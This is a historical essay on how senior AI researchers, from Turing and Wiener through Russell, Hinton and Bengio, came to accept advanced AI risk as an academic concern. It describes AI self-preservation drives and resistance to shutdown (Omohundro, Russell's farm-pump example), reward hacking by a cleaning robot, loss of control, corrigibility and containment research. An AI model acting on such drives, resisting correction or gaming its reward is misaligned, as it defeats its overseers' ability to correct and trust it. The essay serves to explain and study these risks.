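# Senior computer scientists and the acceptance of advanced AI risk as an academic concern

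## Early warnings and why computer scientists set them aside

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that AI systems much more capable than today's will cause catastrophic harm, including harm that nobody intended. At its worst, it is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Mathematicians who helped found computing wrote about the possibility between 1951 and 1965. For roughly the next half-century, few senior computer scientists took it up, and most who considered it thought it far-fetched.

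Opinion among senior researchers then changed considerably. In August 2009 a panel of leading researchers gave interim findings on the long-term future of AI to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported general scepticism about the dramatic predictions and a suggestion that the field tell the public how unlikely radical outcomes were. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The core of the argument was already more than forty years old in 2009, so its novelty cannot explain the change.

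### Turing, Wiener and Good

*Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk broadcast by the BBC on 15 May 1951, asked whether a computer could ever deserve to be called a brain. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, argued from universality: given the right program, a digital computer can reproduce the output of any other calculating machine. If a brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, then a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He acknowledged that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy rules out such a calculation even in theory. He also said that the computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, unless storage improved, and that nobody knew how to write the program.

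The warning comes late in Turing's talk, among the reasons why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. Turing said that a machine that can think might think better than we do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats could in theory overtake us too, but he thought the danger from machines was closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years, so he called it "remote but not astronomically remote". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quoted the passage without that estimate, which makes Turing sound more alarmed than he was. Turing mostly feared humiliation, and he did not explain why a machine might resist being turned off.

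Turing answered a reassurance that people had offered since the nineteenth century. Ada Lovelace had written then that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing accepted that a machine follows its orders, but denied that whoever gives them must understand what the results will be. In another radio talk from about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) added that an intelligent machine would need to learn from experience.

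By 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), thought that a checkers program that learned from its games had already escaped its maker's fully effective control. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, described how such programs worked. The simplest kind scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have been most closely associated with winning, and switches to those. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy in the endgame.

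Wiener first argued that machines act faster than people, so people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished. An off switch does not solve this problem, because the operator also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. In another example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Researchers now use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

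Wiener's other argument was about goals. He recalled stories in which magic grants a wish to the letter, such as "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. He saw the same danger in a machine built to fight a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He wrote that if people cannot step in before the action is complete, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is the problem of alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want.

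Neither argument depends on machines being more intelligent than people. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. His article is therefore harder to dismiss than many later warnings, because even someone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible still has to answer it.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, proposed the idea that later critics attacked most. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people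 needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but he did not establish how much better each machine would be, how soon it would arrive, or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. He also guessed that once engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

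Good became more pessimistic about where machine intelligence would lead. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he allowed for either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and held that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 paper opened with the hopeful claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports a biographical note that Good wrote for an award ceremony in 1998, when he was over eighty. In the note, which nobody read out at the ceremony, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

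AI researchers had the chance to hear this argument early. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces Good's note that the paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, including one in the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineering society's winter meeting. Little came of it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of thinking about AI and extinction, describes most work on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative, with no formal models or observations to support it.

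### Development outside computer science departments

After 2000, the people who turned these speculations into a body of argument mostly worked outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI, and its aim later became dealing with the dangers of advanced AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's intelligence explosion and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from it. Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI", meaning a system whose actions are on the whole benevolent and good for humanity. He also proposed that such a system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, where their wishes agreed. This was a philosophy of design and left open,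 for instance, how much agreement would be enough.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kinder. Burden retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to interfere, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not obviously help, because the system can never be certain that it has counted correctly and so has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for recounting them.

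Steve Omohundro supplied a step that Turing had left out, arguing that a goal-seeking system will develop certain "drives" whatever its goal is, because they help with almost any goal. It has a reason to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve its goal if it no longer exists. It also has reasons to acquire resources, to improve itself and to prevent changes to its goal, since a system with a new goal would stop pursuing the old one. Its planning would therefore lead it to resist being switched off, even if nobody had built in hostility or a wish to live. The argument assumes that an AI system is an agent that consistently maximises some quantity. As Burden points out, human beings do not obviously behave like that, so general intelligence does not seem to require it, and it is unclear whether advanced AI systems would.

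Much of this appeared on websites and in institute papers, which academic computer scientists had no professional reason to read. Some did read it, including Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, who recommended Yudkowsky's writings to a reader of his blog but doubted that AI has a single "key" or that anyone would find one soon. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument for an academic audience and noted that many people now called the intelligence explosion the "singularity".

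The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay that mentioned the physical extinction of the human race. The futurist Ray Kurzweil came close to promising a singularity, which he dated to 2045. Martin Rees, an astronomer who took other threats to civilisation seriously, placed both men at or beyond "the visionary fringe", as Burden recounts. A computer scientist who came across the subject in 2008 was likely to do so through claims like Vinge's and Kurzweil's.

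### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and the president of AAAI, convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard machine learning textbook, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led a winning team in a self-driving car race. The panel did not include Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro or Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook and later became the best-known advocate of the concern within the field.

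The society asked the panel to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to concerns about losing control of them. It also asked for a view on guidelines for research and on policies to constrain autonomous systems. In its request, the society cited Good and Vinge, along with films and Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics.

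Three subgroups divided the work. David McAllester led the one on "pace, concerns, control", which dealt with long-term fears. Its members observed that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tend to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. They also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup wanted researchers to explain to outsiders why scientists were comfortable, and to turn attention back to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

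The panel still recommended research on better methods for understanding and verifying the full range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes, a concern Wiener had shared. Some panelists also asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion, a classification of the forms that self-accelerating intelligence might take, and an assessment of how likely and how dangerous each form was, which suggests that they considered the question open.

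The second subgroup took up "shorter-term challenges" and favoured work on privacy, on smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control, and on systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also considered threats from criminals and hostile governments. Future malware might learn about individuals over long periods and then secretly act against them. The co-chairs knew of no such case, but the panelists wanted defensive research to begin before one occurred. AAAI's page lists this subgroup, under Milind Tambe, as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", although the interim report contains no forecast of timing.

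David Waltz chaired the subgroup on ethical and legal questions. Its members discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system makes a damaging and unforeseen decision, for example about medical treatment or weapons targeting. They also discussed how people would be affected by living with machines that appear to care about them but feel nothing.

After several months of email and telephone discussion, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz and Selman chose it partly for its pleasant setting and partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. The co-chairs wanted to show the same sense of social responsibility and to write something equally crisp and readable, but they insisted that the two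 situations were otherwise different. The biologists had faced a sudden new power to modify genes and met amid a recent moratorium on the research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own practitioners openly called somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought only non-experts felt any urgency, citing as an example Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and the film that was to follow it.

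AAAI's page about the study, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists a *New York Times* story of 25 July 2009 headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The co-chairs, however, reported that the scientists had mostly found worry in other people.

The interim report is thin as expert judgement. It contains no probabilities, and it calls for scientists to share their reasons for comfort but gives few beyond the slow pace of the field. It does not mention the argument about drives or any of the work from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes. The members reviewed "prior writings" and so may have read that work, but in print they responded to the views of Kurzweil, the novelists and the film-makers.

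### Why the profession was comfortable

Slow progress was the best reason for setting the warnings aside, and in 2009 it was a good one. Researchers had spent decades on problems that small children can solve, and no system in use came near the general ability that Good's argument depends on. A specialist who compared the programs in her laboratory with the machines in Vinge's essay had reason to think such machines were very far off. But slow progress was evidence about when they might be built, and much weaker evidence about whether people could control them afterward.

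The field also had a record of promising too much. In 1951 Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that an examiner would find it extremely hard to tell it from a man. No machine could do this by then. Funders and researchers had lived through "AI winters", periods when interest and money dried up after excitement had run ahead of results, and as late as 2008 some expected another in the following decade, as Critch and Krueger (2020) recall in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Someone who had lived through this would hear a prediction of superhuman machines as a more pessimistic version of the old hype, and might reasonably fear that repeating it would damage the field's credibility again.

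Critch and Krueger, two AI researchers who wanted their colleagues to work on extinction risk, observed that the idea had first become popular as a science-fiction trope and that sensational press coverage deterred some academics. They also pointed out that computer science had no custom of discussing in print the harm a new technique might do. In 2018, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, had complained that this was like medical researchers reporting a treatment's benefits but not its side effects. Without such a custom, a researcher who warns of a distant catastrophe has no journal section to publish in and no obvious colleagues to review the work.

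The source of a warning is weak evidence about its truth, and Turing, Wiener and Good were not cranks. But the sceptics of 2009 could fairly reply that in half a century nobody had produced an experiment, or a system that anyone could examine, that showed the feared behaviour. Their confidence therefore depended heavily on the pace of research, which soon changed. From 2012 better hardware let researchers train neural networks with many more layers, known as deep learning, and within a few years such networks had learned to recognise images well, play most Atari video games at a human level and defeat a world champion at Go.

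## How senior computer scientists first took up the concern, 2013 to 2017

Almost twenty years before he campaigned on the question, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote about what would follow if AI research succeeded. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his textbook with Peter Norvig, first appeared in late 1994 with a section called "What if we do succeed?" He explained in a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, that people in the field had not seemed to be thinking about this much, probably because success was too far away.

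His own treatment was light. *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of Russell's slides from January 2015, reproduces a passage that seems to come from that section. The passage compares AI researchers to the literary theorists in a David Lodge novel who are confused when somebody asks, "What if you were right?" It then mentions futurists who thought that humanity's survival might matter less once humans had created higher intelligences, and ends with "Something to think about, anyway."

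In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalled that in 1994 he could see that controlling a machine smarter than its makers would be a problem, but did not understand well why the makers would fail to control it. He compared the situation to a gorilla asking whether its ancestors should have produced humans, though he conceded that the analogy was inexact because gorillas did not consciously design us. The third edition of the field's standard textbook came out in 2009, the year in which the AAAI panel reported its scepticism. Readers of the online forum LessWrong, in the thread *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, pointed out that this edition already explained the intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Students could therefore read about arguments that the panel's interim report left out.

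### Beijing and the Hawking article

Russell first put the question to a large audience of colleagues at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Beijing. His panel there, "AI: what if we succeed?", took place on 9 August 2013 (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). In his opening slides, *The Future of AI*, he called success the biggest "and perhaps the last event in human history". He asked the panel what the plausible best and worst cases were and what researchers should do now.

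Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, recalled in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that they had doubted anyone would come on a Friday afternoon with no more contributed papers to follow, but the hall was full, fuller than for many plenary talks. The discussion was "intense but cordial". The panellists argued about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats, and when one of them said that past destruction had only ever struck some group of people, Bryson answered that groups are getting bigger. Sebastian Thrun, who had also sat on the AAAI panel, was extremely optimistic. Bryson recalled that Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists. She thought the subject was AI ethics, a label he resisted. Although the turnout showed curiosity about the subject, nothing in her account suggests that the panel persuaded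 the audience.

In the spring of 2014 Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote an article prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine. The Huffington Post published it in April as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, recommended it to its readers. *The Independent* published a version on 1 May, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". They argued that humanity would not simply wait if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, but was doing more or less that about AI.

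Hawking and his co-authors complained that little serious research on the problem took place outside the four non-profit institutes they named. They had a stake in two of the four. Moss (2014) noted for Cambridge's philosophy faculty that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and that Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Russell was also the only computer scientist among the co-authors, so a sceptical colleague could still regard the worry as something that physicists had brought in from outside.

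### The argument about objectives

By late 2014 Russell had the explanation he had lacked in 1994, and he gave it in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). When a machine optimises an objective that depends on only k of a situation's n variables, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

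For example, a farm has 100 units of water a day to divide between its crops and a river. The owner values both, with diminishing returns, so her satisfaction is √x + √y, where x is the water for the crops and y is the water left in the river. She puts a machine in control of the pumps but gives it an objective that counts only the crops, so it maximises √x.

| Water to crops (x) | Water left in river (y) | Machine's score (√x) | Owner's satisfaction (√x + √y) |
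|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.75 | 14.07 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The owner does worse as the machine gets better at its task. A clumsy controller that got no further than 60 units would do her almost no harm, and she might conclude that her instructions had been good. A perfect optimiser drains the river, because its objective does not include the river and even the last unit of water adds to its score. That unit adds only 0.05 to the score and reduces the river's value to the owner by a full point.

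The river is harmed because the crops need its water. The machine would have no reason to change the colour of the pump house, which does not affect the crops, so Russell wrote "often" and not "always". But a more capable machine has more ways to affect its score, so more of the things people care about become useful to it as resources. Adding the river to the objective would protect the river but not anything else the owner forgot to mention.

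So far the owner can still turn off the pumps when she sees the riverbed. To explain how she could lose control, Russell relied on Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself. A machine that could foresee the owner's visit would have a reason to prevent it, since no water reaches the crops when the pumps are off. This requires only "competent decision making". The machine could affect humanity without robots, through an internet connection alone, because people can be affected by words.

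The argument's claim about omitted variables is close to a mathematical fact, and programmers constantly see small cases of it. Its claim about resistance, however, applies only to a system that plans far enough ahead to take its own shutdown into account, and nobody had built one by 2014. Russell acknowledged this limit in the Quanta Magazine interview when he discussed DQN, the Google DeepMind network that had learned to play Atari games. He said it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal, because it could act only inside the game and had no robot arm to tamper with the console. A proof would be much harder, he said, for a system that acted in the real world and could reach the mechanism that produced its score.

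### Learning the objective from behaviour

Russell's remedy was to have machines infer their objective from human behaviour instead of having people write it down. This approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, works out which rewards would explain an observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and works out which behaviour earns the most. Russell had proposed the idea in 1998, long before he campaigned on risk, and developed it in a 2000 paper with Andrew Ng. In an example he gave Quanta Magazine, a domestic robot sees its owner get out of bed, make coffee and then look happy. The robot should learn that coffee is part of what people value in the morning.

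On the farm, the machine would model the owner as maximising √x + w√y and try to estimate w, the weight she gives the river. Her best split satisfies y/x = w². If she has always left 20 units in the river (y) and given 80 to the crops (x), y/x is 0.25 and w is 0.5. If she has always split the water evenly, w is 1. Once it has estimated w, the machine can run the pumps as she would and adjust sensibly in a drought she has never faced.

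The method works only to the extent that people act on their values. If the owner had drained the river through carelessness, the machine would calculate that w is zero and keep draining it for her. Russell listed the obvious difficulties on his slides: people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values differ. He replied that there is a vast amount of evidence about what people do and how others judge it, and that companies need the same research, since even a simple household robot must learn not to cook the cat.

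He also sketched a cooperative version, in which the machine tries to maximise the human's payoff while uncertain what that payoff is. It would begin with a broad range of possible values and explore cautiously, because a step that is harmless under one set of values may be terrible under another. A machine uncertain where w lay between 0 and 2 would have good reason to leave some water in the river until it learned more. In 2015 this was a research proposal. Russell called his aim "provably" beneficial AI, and told Quanta Magazine that the phrase was deliberately provocative. He did not know whether a value function good enough for the systems of the time would be good enough for much more capable ones.

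### What a co-chair of the 2009 panel thought had changed

Bart Selman had co-chaired the 2009 panel, so his slides are an unusual record of how someone near the centre of the profession explained its change in attitude. The slides are undated, but they share their title, "Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?", with a session on 4 January 2015 at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Selman as a speaker in that session with Nick Bostrom, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk.

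In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment "among a good fraction of AI researchers", because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning assuming that something else would describe the system's surroundings, but nothing could. Selman gave the example of Stanley, the Stanford car that Thrun's team had raced in 2005, which he said drove around "blind". Once systems could see and hear, decades of existing methods suddenly became usable in the real world.

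Selman also pointed to deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data before they worked well. He noted that nobody had predicted this and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. Finally, Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in AI on a scale the field had never seen. He thought that combining perception, learning and planning would change AI again, but he was unsure whether machines would acquire common sense. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", in which a reader knows at once that "it" means the table.

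These reasons all concern the pace of the field, and Selman cited no new result on whether people could control a very capable machine. The comfort of 2009 had rested mainly on slow progress, so faster progress was enough to disturb it. His "good fraction" is an impression rather than a survey finding, and he presented it to an audience that organisers had invited because of its interest in the subject.

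Selman also admitted that researchers had no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 had faced immediate danger from particular experiments and could contain them physically. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict the underlying technology, which self-driving cars also need. He preferred to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI module to monitor it.

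### A letter that sceptics could sign

The San Juan conference brought the outsiders of the previous decade together with senior computer scientists. Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk funded and organised it. Norvig, Russell, Selman, Eric Horvitz and the three founders of DeepMind served on the scientific committee, and Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge joined the discussion after Selman's talk. The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission.

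An open letter drafted by Russell came out the same month. The version printed later as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) makes a modest request for more research on making increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Its strongest warning is a reference to "potential pitfalls". It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, or use the word "risk".

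The letter repeats, almost word for word, the 2014 article's sentence that the potential benefits are huge, since everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. In the article, a warning that success might be the last event in human history soon followed. Russell left that warning out of the letter, which goes on to recommend research. The letter also cites the AAAI panel as a forerunner without mentioning the panel's scepticism, so that a cautious AAAI member could sign it as a continuation of the society's own work.

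The contested ideas went into an attached agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out in full in a paper also called *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its first half covers jobs, law, weapons, privacy and the engineering of reliable systems, and it divides reliability into four problems. Verification concerns whether engineers built the system right, validity whether they built the right system, security whether outsiders can manipulate it, and control whether people can still fix a faulty system once it is running. *Research Priorities* illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Told to clean up as much dirt as possible, the robot empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. A proof that the robot meets its specification could not have caught this error, which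 is in the specification itself.

The second half applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people in most cognitive tasks. Its topics include "corrigible" systems, which do not try to avoid shutdown or correction, and "containers" for systems that might do harm outside them. It also raises the problem of a machine that repeatedly rewrites itself. Such a machine cannot simply prove that its successor will be safe, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from proving in the obvious way that another system as powerful as itself is reliable.

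Russell and colleagues said this half depended on a "non-negligible" chance of success in the foreseeable future, and compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn down. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The Rutherford story shows that a great expert can be wrong, but many confident predictions of progress in AI have also failed. The insurance comparison is better, though insurers know how often houses burn and nobody had a comparable figure for AI. It supports a modest research budget, which is all Russell and colleagues asked for.

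The first signatories included Russell, the AAAI president Tom Dietterich, the president of IJCAI, the two co-chairs of the 2009 panel, and the leading figures in deep learning, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro, who were all absent from the 2009 panel, also signed. *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes, printed the letter and the agenda in its Winter 2015 issue and reported nearly 7,000 signatures. Russell and colleagues later put the number above 8,000. Journalists, students and filmmakers also signed, so the total is a poor measure of opinion among AI researchers, and the first signatories are better evidence.

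Even those names show agreement only with what the letter contains. Dietterich, who signed second, immediately after Russell, objected that same year to rhetoric that likens AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which too much intelligence in one place sets off a runaway explosion. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, he called this an inaccurate picture of the risks (Dietterich, 2015). Because signatories did not have to say how dangerous AI was, the letter made it respectable to work on keeping AI under control.

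Musk, who had signed the letter, gave $10 million for a research programme run by the Future of Life Institute. *The Future of AI* (2016), the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, confirms the sum. About 300 research groups had applied by the end of March 2015, according to Quanta Magazine. In July the institute awarded about $7 million, part of it from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to 37 projects, or roughly one applicant in eight. The programme gave academics a reason to write proposals on the subject and colleagues a reason to review them. But a grant application is weak evidence of what the applicant fears, and only some of the money went to technical work on control, because the programme also covered economics, ethics and philosophy.

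### A standing study, a list of problems and a set of principles

Horvitz, the other co-chair of the 2009 panel, wanted something that would last longer than a letter. He proposed a long-term study to Stanford University early in 2014, and the university accepted in June. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the idea directly to the AAAI panel, whose questions he thought were too large for one setting. A standing committee would appoint a new panel every five years to report on AI and its effects on people and society.

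Loss of control is one of eighteen topics in Horvitz's memo. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would make them less likely. He also wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and worried that fear might slow or stop valuable research. He thought delays in putting useful AI into hospitals and cars would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. Horvitz did not accept Russell's view of the risk, but he had given the subject a permanent place at a leading university.

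The study's first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Russell said in *Defining Intelligence* that the panel had basically denied that human-level AI was even possible, and that if this was the AI community's official position, "they should all just resign". The report's claim was much weaker than a denial that human-level AI is possible, and Russell had conceded in his own slides that few AI researchers believed superintelligence was near. Still, the dispute shows how much two early signatories' projects could differ a year and a half after the letter.

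Also in 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues restated much of Russell's argument for people who train neural networks, in a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Two of the co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had been at San Juan as graduate students. The paper dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed machine-learning systems, and used an imaginary cleaning robot as its running example. A robot rewarded only for cleaning might knock over a vase, a harmful side effect like the drained river in the earlier example. If it covers up a mess so that it no longer sees any, it is "hacking" its reward. The paper also discussed how to supervise a system when human feedback is limited, let it explore without disaster, and keep it reliable in conditions unlike those of its training.

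A doctoral student could run experiments on every problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with the systems of 2016, which weakened the sceptics' complaint that there was nothing to test. But the problems were testable because the paper set aside the more extreme scenarios. Teaching a robot not to break vases is useful, but success is weak evidence of whether a far more capable machine would resist its owner.

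In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. Participants voted on draft principles for AI, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 percent of them supported. Unlike the letter, the Asilomar principles name catastrophic and existential risks, and call for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Two years earlier Russell had kept such language out of a text meant to be widely signed. Someone who thought the expected impact was close to zero could still endorse that wording. The principles also call for strict safety and control measures on systems that can improve themselves. They were not binding, and the voters had again been invited by the institute.

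### Reception among deep-learning researchers

The public documents come from people who chose to take part. David Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, was already worried when he entered the field in those years, and he gives a bleaker picture. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and gone to study under Bengio in Montreal. He hoped to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, but found that nobody was really thinking about it. For most of his time in the field, he said, the subject was "taboo" and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

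Krueger has also recalled that the deep-learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the hand-written logic and rules that machine learning had replaced. This was unfair to Russell, who had written his thesis on machine learning and whose textbook helped to move the field from rules to probability. But the label had some basis in his proposals. Russell and colleagues hoped to verify systems built from separate modules for prediction, goals and decisions, and a large neural network trained end to end has no such parts. A researcher whose networks had just started to succeed could easily conclude that Russell was worrying about a kind of machine that nobody would build. Ng, Russell's co-author on inverse reinforcement learning, compared the fear of such machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

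Krueger was only one witness, and he spoke years later, as a campaigner who wanted governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI and who blamed the taboo for delaying public debate. Others support parts of his account. Russell and colleagues protested in print that people had called their agenda "anti-AI". Russell thought his colleagues' reasons for ignoring the problem were so easily refuted that they looked like a defensive reaction, and said that companies avoided the subject because they did not want their brands associated with Terminator robots. But he too was a party to the dispute, and he described people avoiding the subject more than being punished for raising it. Neither man named anyone who had lost a post or a grant over it. Bryson's cordial debate in a full hall, as early as 2013, also suggests that any taboo did not cover the whole profession.

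Seniority probably explains some of the difference. Russell had tenure and had co-written the standard textbook when he spoke in Beijing, so a colleague's ridicule could do him little harm. A doctoral student in 2013 needed supervisors, reviewers and hiring committees to take him seriously, and could be afraid even if nobody threatened him. Krueger recalls that open mockery had become less common by about 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that this was cool and tell him about their work on computer vision.

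## Why Hinton, Bengio and others changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter of January 2015, but neither made advanced AI risk his cause until the spring of 2023. Colleagues had told Russell that he did not understand neural networks, but nobody could plausibly say this to Hinton and Bengio, who had won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, looked at the same systems and did not change his mind.

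### What they believed before 2023

Hinton had accepted much of the argument years earlier. Raffi Khatchadourian met him at a London conference while writing *The Doomsday Invention*, a November 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom. Hinton told him he did not expect machines to match people before 2070. He feared that political systems would use such machines to terrorise people, and he remarked that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He carried on with his research anyway because he found the prospect of discovery too attractive to give up.

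This was easier to live with because for decades Hinton thought neural networks might succeed a century later, after his death, according to the *New Yorker* profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023). When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that its world-destroying machine was a neural network, since that made the technology look promising. He also long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, as he told a conference that MIT Sloan reported on in May 2023.

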